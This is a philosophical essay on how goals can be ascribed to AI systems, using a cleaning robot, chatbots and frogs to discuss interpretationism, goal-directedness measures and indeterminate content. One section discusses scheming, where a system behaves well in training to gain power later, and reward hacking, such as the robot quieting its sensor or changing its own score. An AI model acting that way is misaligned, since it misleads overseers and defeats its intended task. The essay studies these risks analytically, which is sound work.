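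Dennett imagines a Martian who can predict human behaviour particle by particle and has never thought of people as having minds. A woman answers the telephone and says that her husband is coming home within the hour, is bringing his boss to dinner and should pick up some wine. A human listener predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian must calculate an enormous number of physical interactions to make the same prediction, and would be astonished by the human's success.

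According to Dennett, having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way. But he thinks they are real patterns in behaviour, which the Martian has missed, rather than something people make up. He compares them to a computer built in the Game of Life, a grid of squares that turn on and off according to simple rules. You need to know what a computer is to see it in the flickering squares, but it is there whether or not you see it.

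Dennett accepts that a thermostat has a few beliefs and desires, although its beliefs are hardly about temperature. If we connected the same device to a water tank or a train, it would regulate the water level or the speed. A system with more senses and more ways of acting is harder to connect to something else, because its organisation fits one kind of environment. Dennett thinks real representation doesn't begin at any particular point in the progression from thermostats to people.

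Dennett also reverses the usual order of explanation. We first find that the intentional stance works, and then interpret some of the system's inner states as representations because of how they help to regulate its behaviour, rather than inferring goals from representations we have already found. An interpretationist therefore rejects premise 2 of the circularity objection, the claim that having a goal requires a state directed at an outcome, and holds that the goal belongs to the pattern as a whole. Dennett can also answer Searle's example of the falling stone, because saying that the stone wants to reach the centre of the earth adds no predictions to those of the formula for its fall.

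### Choosing among interpretations

Under Dennett's rules, an interpreter uses desires to decide which beliefs to attribute, and uses those beliefs to attribute further desires. With people, we can start from the needs we share with them. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* points out that this is harder with an AI system, because we can't assume that it wants food, comfort or even survival.

Davidson and Lewis proposed more general principles. Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language and knows only which sentences the speaker accepts in which circumstances. To work out what the sentences mean, the interpreter has to assume that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about obvious things. If the speaker accepts a certain sentence whenever it rains, the sentence is probably about rain. Davidson called this assumption the principle of charity. He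 thought it was necessary, not just useful, because we could not make sense of a creature as having beliefs at all if we took most of them to be false.

In his 1974 version, Lewis asks how all the physical facts about a person could determine what that person believes and wants. One of his principles is that the beliefs and desires we ascribe should make the person's behaviour rational. Another, his own principle of charity, is that we should ascribe the beliefs and desires we think the person ought to have. These can differ from ours. If someone grew up with misleading evidence, we should ascribe the false beliefs we would have formed from it.

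The difference between the two kinds of charity matters when the cleaning robot parks under the low sofa. If we interpret it so that its beliefs are as true as possible, we should say that it wants a quiet sensor and correctly believes it has one. If we follow Lewis, we can also say that it wants a clean floor and has made a reasonable mistake, since the sensor is its only evidence. Charity about desires would have to decide between these interpretations, but it gives little help, because asking what we would want in the robot's place makes sense only if we first attribute some human needs to it.

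*What Does ChatGPT Want?*, by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, applies interpretationism to chatbots. When a passenger asks the railway company's chatbot for the cheapest ticket to Leeds, we could say that the chatbot wants to produce likely text. This fits its pre-training, but we can predict almost nothing from it unless we already know which text is likely. If we say instead that the chatbot wants to help the passenger, we can predict that it will ask for the date, compare fares and correct a misspelt station. An interpretationist therefore has a good reason to prefer the second description, even though most of the chatbot's training consisted of predicting text.

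But the second description also has exceptions. If the chatbot praises passengers' bad travel plans, we may predict it better by saying that it wants to please them. And if someone tells the same model to play a rude ticket inspector, neither description works. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* therefore ascribes agency to a language model together with its prompt. This is reasonable for predicting one conversation, but it means that the underlying model may have no single set of goals across conversations.

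### The interpreter's own goals

An interpreter also has beliefs and goals. If the robot wants a clean floor only because somebody interprets it as wanting one, the interpreter's beliefs seem to need another interpreter, and so on without end. Dennett cannot end this regress by making an exception for human minds, since he thinks human intentionality is derived too.

An interpretationist can reply that nobody has to do any interpreting, because the robot wants whatever an ideal interpreter who knew all the relevant facts would say it wants. This explains how a fox could have desires before there were any people, but an ideal interpreter still seems to be somebody with beliefs. Lewis avoided this problem by treating the interpreter as a dramatic device. He asked which beliefs and desires are determined by the physical facts together with his principles, and nobody needs to carry out that calculation.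 This works well for the principle that a person's behaviour should be rational, if we can define rationality without mentioning an interpreter, for example as choosing the action with the highest expected value. It works less well for the principle of charity, because in Lewis's version what people ought to want depends on what we would want, so the account still relies on some of the interpreter's values.

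A better reply is that a pattern can exist without anyone using it. Suppose a record of the robot's movements is much shorter if we describe them as a way of removing dirt. It would be shorter even if nobody had ever read it. An interpreter discovers this fact, just as someone watching the Game of Life discovers the computer in it, so the regress never starts.

*Grokking the Intentional Stance* draws a different lesson from the Martian, arguing that whether something has beliefs depends partly on the observer's abilities. If the Martian can predict people without treating them as having minds, then people have no beliefs from his point of view. If that were right, the regress would return, because the Martian's point of view would need explaining too. But Dennett's story seems to support the opposite conclusion. Although the Martian can predict the car by calculation, the woman's words still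 provide a much shorter way to predict it, so the pattern exists whether or not he needs it.

Some interpretationists also say that minds interpret themselves. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* suggests that we experience ourselves as having goals because some parts of the mind take the intentional stance towards other parts. Dennett argues that any creature that observes, predicts and communicates will have to see itself this way. This may be true, but it doesn't stop the regress. If Priya wanted a drink only because part of her brain interpreted her as wanting one, we would still have to explain how that part came to have a view about drinks. Self-interpretation can explain why people find the intentional stance unavoidable, but the existence of the pattern has to ground the goal.

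### Goals as short descriptions

If goals are patterns that make prediction cheaper, we need a way to say how much cheaper. In the dialogue between Ramana and colleagues, John proposes to measure this by the length of computer programs. Sometimes the shortest program that reproduces some data has the form

argmax over x of objective(x), subject to constraints(x)

which means "find the x that does best by this objective within these limits". If a program of this form is much shorter than any other, then the data look as though something had optimised them for that objective.

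Suppose the robot makes 10,000 moves, each in one of four directions. Listing the moves takes two bits each, or 20,000 bits. A program might reproduce the same moves from a map of the room, the limits of the battery and the instruction to remove as much dirt as possible. If this program takes 4,000 bits, describing the robot as having a goal saves 16,000. John's own example is a network that has learned to play the board game Go. Its weights look random, but one can describe much of their structure by saying that they come from training a network of a certain size to win.

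Steve objects that the initial state of the universe and the laws of physics might give the shortest description of everything. John answers that we should measure how much a goal shortens the description for someone who already has certain background knowledge. Physicists can even express the laws of physics as an optimisation, deriving a moving object's path by minimising a quantity called the action. Once we know this, the question is whether a further objective shortens the description any more.

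The definition therefore still depends on an observer, but only to choose a programming language and a body of background knowledge. After that, the length of the shortest program is a mathematical fact. The choice of language matters little for long records, because switching languages changes the length of every shortest program by at most a fixed amount. Background knowledge can matter more. If two observers know different things about floors and sensors, "clean floor" may be the shorter objective for one and "quiet sensor" for the other. Ramana welcomes this because the definition then lets observers differ without letting them attribute whatever goals they like.

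### Agency by endorsement

Demski's definition has an observer from the start. Suppose that Alice and Bob both think a coin has an even chance of landing heads, and then Bob sees how it landed. Alice now endorses Bob's belief about the coin, meaning that if she learned what he thought, she would think the same:

P_A(x | P_B(x) = p) = p

Here P_A and P_B are the probabilities that Alice and Bob give to claims, and x is the claim that the coin landed heads. If Alice learns that Bob gives x a probability of p, she gives it the same probability.

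Demski extends this from beliefs to choices. Alice sees Bob as pursuing an objective if she would copy his choice, were she to have that objective and learn what he chose. She does not need to share his objective. For example, a detective can see a burglar as trying to open a safe because she would use the combination he has chosen if she wanted the safe open herself.

Demski's definition avoids a difficulty in an earlier proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky imagined a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He could predict where they would end up but not any of the turns. He proposed measuring the driver's power to achieve a goal by how much better the result is than if the driver had turned at random. To make the comparison, an observer has to imagine the journey without the driver's purpose, which requires already knowing where in the world that purpose is located.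 Under Demski's definition, Alice can keep all her honest beliefs about the driver.

The definition works poorly for agents less capable than the observer. A parent can see that a child is trying to finish a jigsaw puzzle even if the parent would not copy the child's choice of piece. Demski suggests judging such an agent from the point of view of an observer with less knowledge or less time to think. This may give the right answer, but the result then depends on which observer we choose.

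The definition requires Alice to have beliefs and a way of making choices, so it cannot explain where beliefs and goals first come from. It is more useful as an account of what somebody does when they recognise an agent.

### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turn Dennett's idea into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a row of squares, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on and moves towards it with probability 0.8. They calculate how well we can predict the mouse's moves by assuming that it is trying to get the cheese.

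First they give each outcome a utility, which is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Then they consider mice of every level of competence at getting cheese. For each level they choose the policy that is otherwise as random as possible, so as not to assume anything else about the mouse. In this example, such a policy has the form

π(d | s) = exp(β · U(d, s)) / Σ exp(β · U(d′, s))

where d is the direction the mouse takes, s is the position of the cheese, U is the resulting utility, and the sum is over both directions. The number β represents competence. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β increases it gets the cheese more reliably.

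Finally, they find the value of β at which the model best predicts the real mouse's moves, and compare its predictions with random guessing. For the mouse that gets the cheese 80 per cent of the time, this value is log 2. The log probability the model assigns to the mouse's actual moves averages −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

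Doubling all the utilities makes no difference, because halving β gives the same predictions. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, since its behaviour is just as far from random. A system always scores zero for an outcome it cannot affect, so a stone has no goal of getting cheese.

MacDermott and colleagues also tested the measure on a simulated agent that had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blew it off course. The more random they made its actions, the lower it scored. Enlarging the area that counted as the goal also lowered the agent's score for reaching it, because more policies would have succeeded by accident. But when they searched for the utility function that best predicted the agent's actions, its score stayed high, because it always went to the nearest part of the area and so behaved as if that part were its goal.

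According to one of their theorems, if a system's actions affect one outcome only by way of another, the system scores at least as highly for the earlier outcome as for the later one. In the training rooms, the cleaning robot's movements affected the sensor only by removing dirt, so it would score at least as highly for the state of the floor as for the state of the sensor, even if its goal all along was to keep the sensor quiet.

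This measure depends on which variables the observer chooses. With enough utility functions to choose from, any system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score for the goal of performing exactly the actions it performs. MacDermott and colleagues note that measuring a language model's goals with respect to its own text would therefore be uninformative. If the observer leaves out the variable that a system pursues, the score may be misleadingly low. The score also depends on the situations in which the system has been observed, and two almost identical policies can get very different scores if an early choice takes them to different places. MacDermott and colleagues recommend treating a score as evidence about a system's goals and warn that a low score doesn't show that the system has none.

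### What a system would do if its actions had different effects

A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe. Judged only by what it does, it is well suited to stopping the water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines an agent as a system that would follow a different policy if its actions had different effects.

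Their example is a mouse on ice. It usually moves in the direction it chooses but sometimes slips the other way, and the cheese is usually on the right. If an experimenter moves the cheese to the left often enough for the mouse to learn this, the mouse will start going left. If the experimenter makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slips the other way, it will learn to choose the direction opposite to the cheese. These changes in its policy show that it was going right in order to get cheese.

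Such experiments can also distinguish a system's goals from its means of achieving them. The experimenter changes how a variable behaves and checks whether the system's policy changes. They then repeat the test after cutting that variable off from everything it affects. If the policy still changes, the variable is itself part of the system's goal.

A thermostat fails the test for agency. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They say the same about reinforcement learning. The training process adapts to a change in the environment, but the finished policy generally doesn't, because its weights no longer change. The cleaning robot is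 therefore probably not an agent on this definition. A chatbot may be a partial exception. If a passenger tells it that the "book" button now cancels tickets, it may stop pressing the button even though its weights stay the same.

Whether a mouse would change direction doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. But an observer decides where the system ends, and which goal the system has can depend on that decision. If we count the robot and its training software as the system, it pursues a sensor that detects no dirt, because the software checks only the sensor's reading and would reward the robot for parking under a sofa. If we also include the engineers, who would notice the dirt and rewrite the reward function, the system pursues a clean floor.

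The number of agents can also depend on how much detail the observer includes. Some reinforcement learning systems consist of an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward each action will bring. In a detailed description, Kenton and colleagues find two agents: the actor, whose objective is to choose actions the critic rates highly, and the critic, whose objective is to estimate accurately. In a less detailed description, they find one agent whose objective is reward. They regard both descriptions as accurate.

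### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They object both to behavioural measures and to attempts to find goals inside a system.

In one of their weaker objections to behavioural measures, Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse in a grid without any cheese. Wandering at random is then as good a way of getting cheese as any other, and they argue that this makes every mouse equally directed at cheese. But MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives all these mice a score of zero, which seems right. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this and reply that zero is also the highest score available in that grid, but that doesn't make it a sign of a goal.

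Their example of two mice competing for the same cheese is more troublesome. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, it may have a poor sense of smell or it may be bluffing, and the other mouse's best move depends on which. Each mouse must consider what the other expects it to do. The number of possibilities grows so quickly that calculating the best policy soon becomes impractical, and a measure that ignores the other mouse will give poor predictions. Such measures therefore have a limited range, although a goal may exist even when it is too difficult to calculate.

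Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how specific a goal is. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, something to eat, or cheese now but not tomorrow. An observer can always add another condition to the description of the goal, and the mouse's behaviour so far may fit the new description just as well. This is their best argument, and it applies to every measure that begins with a list of possible goals.

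Looking inside the system does not obviously help. Two systems may pursue the same goal through very different mechanisms, so a detector that works on one may fail on the other. A goal may also depend partly on the outside world. For example, a mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow, without any inner state that distinguishes cheese from other yellow things.

To test whether goals can be read from a network's weights, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks. They then trained another program to identify a network's task from its weights, but it did no better than chance. They take this as evidence that networks do not directly encode their goals, though they allow that the program may have been unsuited to the job. The tasks were also more like SmartCredit's than the cleaning robot's, since the networks only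 classified data. And anyone could find out which task a network had learned by giving it data to classify, so the network contained that information even though this program could not read it from the weights.

In their view, a measure of goal-directedness captures only how well a formal model fits a system. They would rather study how goal-directed behaviour develops in simulations where many agents interact. But different observers can check how well a given model fits a given system, and the fit is a fact about the two. Similarly, a table has a length whether people measure it in inches or centimetres. The problem of specificity is more serious than a choice of units, because the possible goals lead to different predictions about situations nobody has observed.

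### Goal slots and AI risk

Many arguments about AI risk concern what a system will do in such situations. One of the most serious worries is scheming, in which a system behaves well during training to gain power later. According to the counting argument, many final goals would give a system a reason to scheme, while only a few would make it value good behavior for its own sake. If training could produce any of these goals, it seems more likely to produce a schemer.

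The argument is easiest to picture if a system has what the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls a "goal slot". The rest of the system uses its knowledge of the world and its ability to plan to pursue whatever goal the slot contains. Changing the goal would redirect the whole system and leave its abilities intact.

Nora Belrose and Quentin Pope object that AI systems are unlikely to have a separate slot for goals. They reject what they call "goal realism", the view that goals are distinct inner parts which explain behaviour. They defend "goal reductionism", on which a system learns many habits that depend on the situation, and people may then describe the resulting behaviour as the pursuit of a goal. Without a slot, there is no list of possible contents to count. They also argue that a slot would be wasteful, because the system would have to keep abilities and knowledge for goals it never pursues.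 Training a whole network for the tasks at hand usually works better.

Even if a system did contain an explicit objective, Belrose and Pope think it might not be the system's goal. They imagine a hospital program that uses a language model to propose several plans for an operation and a second network to choose the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If the program could consider a vast number of plans, it might choose one in which the staff clean the operating room forever and never operate, because the second network happens to score that plan well. It would be unlikely to blackmail the hospital's managers into cancelling all surgery, although that would prevent lawsuits too. So we can't learn what a system will do just by finding a part labelled "objective". But the example depends on the part that proposes plans not trying to avoid lawsuits itself, and a more capable system might combine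 proposing plans with judging them.

A critic can also accept that goals reduce to something else but argue that they might reduce to mechanisms inside the system rather than to behaviour. Belrose and Pope reply that behaviour seems more basic, because a goal cannot change unless the system's behaviour changes in at least one possible situation. That dependence doesn't show that behaviour is more basic. The temperature of a room can't change without changing what some possible thermometer would read, yet temperature is not a fact about thermometers. Training a network as a whole also doesn't prevent it from developing separate parts, just as evolution selected whole animals that have separate organs such as hearts and kidneys.

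Carlsmith doubts that the distinction between a goal and an engine is always clear. He contrasts "clean" goal-directedness, where the two are separate, with a "messy" kind that emerges from many habits, impulses and rules of thumb. People are somewhere in between. They can plan how to carry out a task they have never done before, but they also take a biscuit as they pass the jar without deciding to. A person's values can also affect their abilities. An animal rights campaigner who takes a job on a factory farm to earn money for charity will probably do it worse than someone who enjoys it, because distress makes the work harder.

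If AI systems are messy in this way, turning a well-behaved system into a schemer may require many changes, which makes the simplest version of the counting argument less convincing. But Carlsmith points out that messy systems can still seek power, as people do. A reliable pattern of seeking power should worry someone who thinks goals are only patterns in behaviour just as much as someone who thinks a goal slot causes the pattern.

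Safety depends on whether the pattern will continue. In response to *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that the stance doesn't explain why we should be able to predict a system's behaviour in new situations. We have reasons to expect our predictions about other people to hold up, because we have seen people in many situations and they are built much as we are. A good description of how an AI system behaved in training gives us no similar reason. Dennett accepts that predictions from the stance can break down in unusual conditions, just as you can't predict what a computer will do in liquid helium from knowing how its software works.

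A low sofa is much more ordinary than liquid helium. In the training rooms, "it wants a clean floor" and "it wants a quiet sensor" were equally good interpretations, so if only past behaviour counts, there was no fact about which was right. Yet the robot's settings already determined whether it would park under the sofa. An interpretationist can account for this by counting everything the robot would do as well as what it has done, as Kenton and colleagues do. The best interpretation may then favour one of the two goals before anyone has seen the robot near a sofa. But to find out which, an observer would have to put the robot in a room with a low sofa or examine the robot's insides.

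## What makes the content of a goal determinate

Suppose the cleaning robot now comes to a low sofa and parks under it while most of the floor is dirty. For any of three reasons, we might be unable to say what it is aiming at.

A goal's content may be determinate but unknown. A wish made over birthday candles is for a particular thing even if the person never tells anyone what it was. Or the content may be vague. An owner who wants a tidy room has no exact number of stray socks in mind, although a room with none is clearly tidy and a room with fifty clearly isn't. Or the content may be indeterminate, meaning that no fact makes it a goal of one kind rather than a quite different kind, so further investigation wouldn't settle which kind it is.

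*Living with semantic indeterminacy* (Bergman, 2024) defines indeterminacy in terms of the conditions that a theory of content sets. For each possible content, the theory gives a condition that a state must meet to have that content. The theory is indeterminate if some state meets the conditions for two or more contents. For example, a crude theory might hold that a thought is about every fact that helped to cause it. Bergman's thought that his mother is tall comes partly from her being 180 cm tall and partly from his visiting his parents for Christmas, so this theory gives the thought both contents. The theory still rules out some contents, such as Neil Armstrong's walk on the moon, which presumably had no part in causing the thought.

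*Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?* (Bergman 2021) compared indeterminacy with vagueness, but Bergman later decided that they are probably different. His thought definitely meets both conditions of the crude theory, whereas it is unclear whether "tall" means at least 179.9 cm, 180.0 cm or 180.1 cm, and equally unclear where the list of acceptable limits ends.

### The frog and the fly

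A frog shoots out its tongue when a small dark thing moves across its field of vision. Such things are often flies in its pond, so the frog gets fed, but it will also snap at an air-gun pellet. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether the inner state that triggers the tongue represents a fly, food, or only a small dark moving thing. If it represents only a small dark moving thing, a frog that swallows a pellet has made no mistake.

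Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection cannot distinguish between these contents. If flies and small dark moving things always occurred together, snapping at one was exactly as useful as snapping at the other. The usual reply is that selection favours a trait only for effects that contributed to survival or reproduction, as it favoured hearts for pumping and not for thumping. This is true, but it doesn't settle the frog's case. Frogs caught flies because the flies were small, dark and moving, and they benefited because the flies were food, so both features help explain why snapping was selected.

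Karen Neander illustrates the difficulty with an antelope. A gene alters the antelope's haemoglobin so that it takes up more oxygen. The antelope can therefore climb to higher ground and reach richer summer pasture, so it stays healthier and has more offspring. Selection favoured the altered haemoglobin for all of these effects, and the history does not determine which of them is its function.

Bergman reports Manolo Martínez's explanation of why people disagree about what the frog's state means. When the frog is in this state, a small dark moving thing is more likely to be nearby than food, so the state would be true more often if it meant "small dark moving thing". But if it meant "food", the frog would gain more, on average, when the state was true.

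Fodor also named the disjunction problem, which the simplest causal theory faced when a small fox set off Joan's cat state. The problem can arise even when nobody makes a mistake. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mick talks about his childhood dog, which reminds Scott of his own childhood cat. The theory then implies that Scott's thought is about cats or talk of dogs. For goals, the problem concerns results instead of causes. If the robot's goal is whatever makes it stop, then its goal is a clean floor or a low sofa or a flat battery, and it succeeds whenever it stops.

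### Near and distant causes

Dretske illustrated another difficulty with ocean bacteria that cannot live where there is much oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which takes them down into the oxygen-free sediment. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can draw them up into oxygen-rich water, where they die. If the magnets' function is to indicate where there is no oxygen, they have given the wrong direction, but if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have worked perfectly. Selection favoured them for indicating both, since the bacteria reached the sediment by following the field.

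Dretske suggested that a state can be about the distant thing if the animal can learn new ways of detecting it, because there is then no fixed list of nearby signals for the state to be about. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, so every animal ends up with a finite list.

Neander instead relies on the difference between means and ends. Our visual system responds to light from a chair as a means of responding to the chair, not the reverse, so we see the chair. This seems right for perception, and it would make the robot's dirt signal about dirt.

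### Quine's rabbit and Kripke's sum

W. V. Quine imagined a linguist among speakers of an unknown language who say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", the obvious translation, but it could also mean "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in a rabbit's life", because all three are present whenever a rabbit is, and pointing at one means pointing at the others. Asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one wouldn't settle the question, because the word the linguist translates as "same" might mean "part of the same animal as". Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct. According to *From indeterminacy to normativity* (2025), he left open how content could ever be definite enough for communication or science.

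Saul Kripke's example, which he developed from Wittgenstein, is about addition. Suppose that somebody has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic replies that by "plus" she has always meant *quus*, where

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

If so, she should have answered 5. All her earlier sums fit both rules. She might say she learned to add by counting, but the sceptic can reply that her "counting" followed a similarly bent rule. The robot could have a bent goal too, such as cleaning floors until its ten-thousandth session and muddying them after that.

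The two examples differ in a way that matters for goals. A hunter who wants a rabbit will set the same traps as one who wants undetached rabbit parts, but somebody who means *quus* will give a different answer from somebody who means *plus* once the numbers are large enough.

### The robot's rival goals

The robot's goal has at least four possible contents: a clean floor, a quiet dirt sensor, a high reward, and dirt out of the sensor's view. In training, hitting a chair also reduced the robot's reward. Each pair of rivals comes apart in some situation:

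| Rivals | Where they come apart | Did this happen in training? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean floor, quiet sensor | A low sofa blocks the sensor while the floor is dirty | No |
| Clean floor, dirt out of view | The robot could push crumbs under a rug | No, the floors were bare |
| Quiet sensor, dirt out of view | A dark stain sets off the sensor, although there is no dirt | No |
| Clean floor, high reward | The quickest way to the last crumbs runs into a chair | Yes |
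| Quiet sensor, high reward | The robot hits a chair just as the sensor goes quiet | Yes |
| Dirt out of view, high reward | A chair stands between the robot and the only dirt it can see | Yes |

The collisions with chairs help narrow down the robot's goal. If the trained robot drives round chairs even when this delays the cleaning, its goal is not simply to get the floor clean as fast as possible. But its goal could still be a clean floor without collisions, or a quiet sensor without collisions, and either would have led to the same actions throughout training as the goal of a high reward. To tell these goals apart, we would need something like an unlocked laptop on which the robot could change its own score, and no training room had one. So when training rules out one rival goal, another with a slightly longer description may still fit, just as *quus* fits the past sums that rule out simpler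 rules.

### What training selected for

The history of selection excludes from a goal's content any result that never affected training. Cleaning wore down the varnish in every session, but the wear didn't affect the reward, so the robot doesn't aim at worn varnish.

History helps less in deciding between the remaining rivals. Removing dirt quietened the sensor, the quiet sensor raised the reward, and the reward strengthened the settings that had led the robot to remove dirt. As with the antelope, each link in the chain contributed to the result.

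Neander's order of means and ends runs in opposite directions for perception and action. The robot detected dirt by means of the sensor, but it quietened the sensor by removing dirt. If the goal is the end that the means served, the robot aims at a quiet sensor or, further along the chain, at reward. However, the last link is not always the goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues against Papineau's theory of desire that people may want sex without wanting babies, even though the babies may have been crucial to fitness. Schulte (2019) argues in *Naturalizing the content of desire* that the standard account of desires is deeply problematic, and proposes another account for basic desires that he thinks gives them determinate content.

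### What the user of a representation needs

On Millikan's theory, the frog's state is about food because the system that uses that state has the function of feeding the frog, and patterns of light on the retina don't feed the frog.

Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, agrees that this approach can choose between successive links in a causal chain, but he thinks it cannot choose between several properties of the same thing. A dragonfly has neurons that fire when a small target moves across its view. Artiga supposes, for simplicity, that dragonflies eat only mosquitoes. The prey a dragonfly's ancestors needed was then a mosquito, but it was also small, nutritious and free of poison. Neander made a similar point about male hoverflies, which chase females. Only fertile females that lived long enough to lay eggs helped the males' ancestors to reproduce, so Millikan's theory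 seems to imply that a male makes a mistake whenever he chases an infertile one.

Artiga's solution is to choose the property that best explains why the others occur together. For instance, cystic fibrosis explains why some patients have both inflamed lungs and low fertility, while neither symptom explains the disease. Similarly, being a mosquito explains why the dragonfly's prey is small and nutritious.

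The needs of the system that uses a representation do little to settle what the robot's goal is. A frog that caught only pellets would starve, but a robot under a sofa loses nothing by leaving the floor dirty. If the robot's settings needed anything during training, they needed reward.

Artiga's rule gives a more attractive answer. In the training rooms, the clean floor explained the quiet sensor and most of the reward, and neither explained the clean floor. By this rule, the robot aims at a clean floor. But Artiga designed the rule for properties of a single thing, and he says it may need changes to apply to beliefs and desires. The rule also gives doubtful results for people. A student's understanding of chemistry may explain both her good marks and her teacher's praise, even if she wants only the praise.

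### What the robot would do

The robot's settings already determine what it would do under a low sofa, so its dispositions may distinguish between goals that fit its training record equally well. Engineers can discover some of these dispositions by testing, as researchers have done with agents trained on the video game CoinRun.

Kripke considered this dispositional answer for "plus" and objected that people are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry a digit still means addition. He also objected that dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long for anyone to read in a lifetime. The second objection hardly matters for a robot that cleans houses, but the first does, because parking under the sofa could be a success if the robot's goal is a quiet sensor, or a mistake if its goal is a clean floor.

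More tests would help. Suppose the robot can also use pictures from a ceiling camera, and we show it the crumbs it has missed. If it comes out and removes them, it had probably made a mistake. If it stays where it is, its goal may be only to keep its sensor quiet, or it may have failed to recognise the crumbs. To tell which dispositions reveal its goal, we have to describe conditions in which it makes no mistakes about the floor, and we can't define these as the conditions in which it cleans properly. Whyte's "normal conditions" for desires had the same problem.

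Some dispositions may reveal no goal at all. A robot might spin on the spot if it were on the deck of a ship in a storm, but this wouldn't show that it had always wanted to spin.

### How the robot works inside

Bergman argues that a state's content becomes more determinate as the state interacts with more of the system. Real frogs can learn very little about catching flies, so he imagines one that can learn more. This frog finds pellets unpleasant to swallow and learns to ignore any speck that follows the pop of an air gun. If its state meant "small dark moving thing", learning would have made the frog worse at representing its surroundings, because it now misses some of those things. It seems better to say that the state was always about food and that the frog has become better at recognising food.

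More generally, if many different signals can produce a state, the state isn't about any one of them. And if it guides many kinds of action, its content isn't whatever makes one of those actions succeed. Bergman thinks human beliefs meet both conditions and therefore have determinate content. He accepts that the argument isn't conclusive, because the content might change as the frog learns, as Schulte suggested to him. He also leaves aside desires and other states that direct action.

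Still, a similar argument could apply to the robot. Suppose it keeps a map of the floor, corrects the map using a camera, a bumper and a scale in its dust bag, and chooses whichever plan it predicts will clear the map of dirt. Suppose it also represents the sensor's reading separately, and can ignore that reading when the other instruments disagree. Engineers who found this would have good reason to say that the robot wants a clean floor. If its planner predicted only the sensor's reading, they would have just as much reason to say that it wants a quiet sensor.

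This evidence is stronger than a record of what the robot has done, but it depends on the map representing the floor. Someone could object that the map instead represents what all the instruments would read. Kripke raised a related problem about calculating machines. Any machine can malfunction, and whether a result counts as a malfunction depends on what the designer wanted the machine to calculate. Engineers did not choose the robot's learned settings one by one, so we can't answer the objection by asking what each setting was meant to do.

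### Natural properties

David Lewis thought that some properties are more natural than others, and that this helps determine what words and thoughts are about. Things with the same mass or electric charge really resemble one another, but things that share a less natural property may not. For example, Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are either green and first examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. A green emerald examined before that date and a blue sapphire examined only afterwards are both grue, but they differ in colour. On Lewis's view, when two interpretations fit somebody's use of a word equally well, the more natural one is correct, so "plus" means addition because addition is more natural than *quus*. Philosophers call this idea reference magnetism.

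Bergman thinks that defenders of function-based theories may use the same distinction. Without it, the history of frogs would fit a strange content such as "an insect before time *t* or a pellet after it", in a case where a researcher feeds every frog that swallows a pellet after *t*. Since many other philosophical problems also require us to set aside such properties, he does not think these theorists have to explain what makes a property natural.

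Naturalness would rule out the interpretation that the robot's goal is "clean floors until the ten-thousandth session". It is less useful for deciding whether the goal is a clean floor or a quiet sensor. What counts as clean depends on people's habits and purposes. For example, sawdust that is dirt in a kitchen may be acceptable in a workshop. A quiet sensor might be just a low voltage in a wire, which is much closer to the properties that physicists study, so if naturalness decided the matter, the robot's goal would probably be the low voltage. We could instead prefer whichever property the robot's network learns most easily, but this would vary between networks, and we would need a reason to think that ease of learning determines content and isn't just evidence of it.

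### When indeterminacy is harmless

Bergman thinks the frog's state really is indeterminate and that this does no harm. Philosophers disagree about what the state's content is, as well as about which theory gives the right answer. He argues that the best explanation of their disagreement is that the state has several contents, which are useful for different purposes. "Small dark moving thing" describes what the state reliably indicates, while "insect" better explains what the frog does next. In his example, a talking frog hears a sentence that is indeterminate in the same way and still knows where to aim its tongue.

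Artiga thinks it is a mistake to say that a state represents all the candidates at once. Scientists don't describe a dragonfly's neurons as representing a small, black, nutritious, non-poisonous mosquito. He thinks a theory should give contents closer to those that scientists and ordinary people ascribe. Bergman can reply that each ascription picks out one of several contents, and that scientists choose the one that suits their question.

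Indeterminacy in a goal can do harm when the system enters situations where the candidate goals recommend different actions. If there is no fact about whether the robot wants a clean floor or a floor whose every part is clean, no harm follows, because those goals always recommend the same action. The frog's rival contents make little practical difference in an ordinary pond, but they could matter beside a shooting range. Indeterminacy between a clean floor and a quiet sensor was harmless in the training rooms but becomes harmful in a house with a low sofa, where the goal of a clean floor would have the robot come out from under the sofa and the goal of a quiet sensor would have it stay there.

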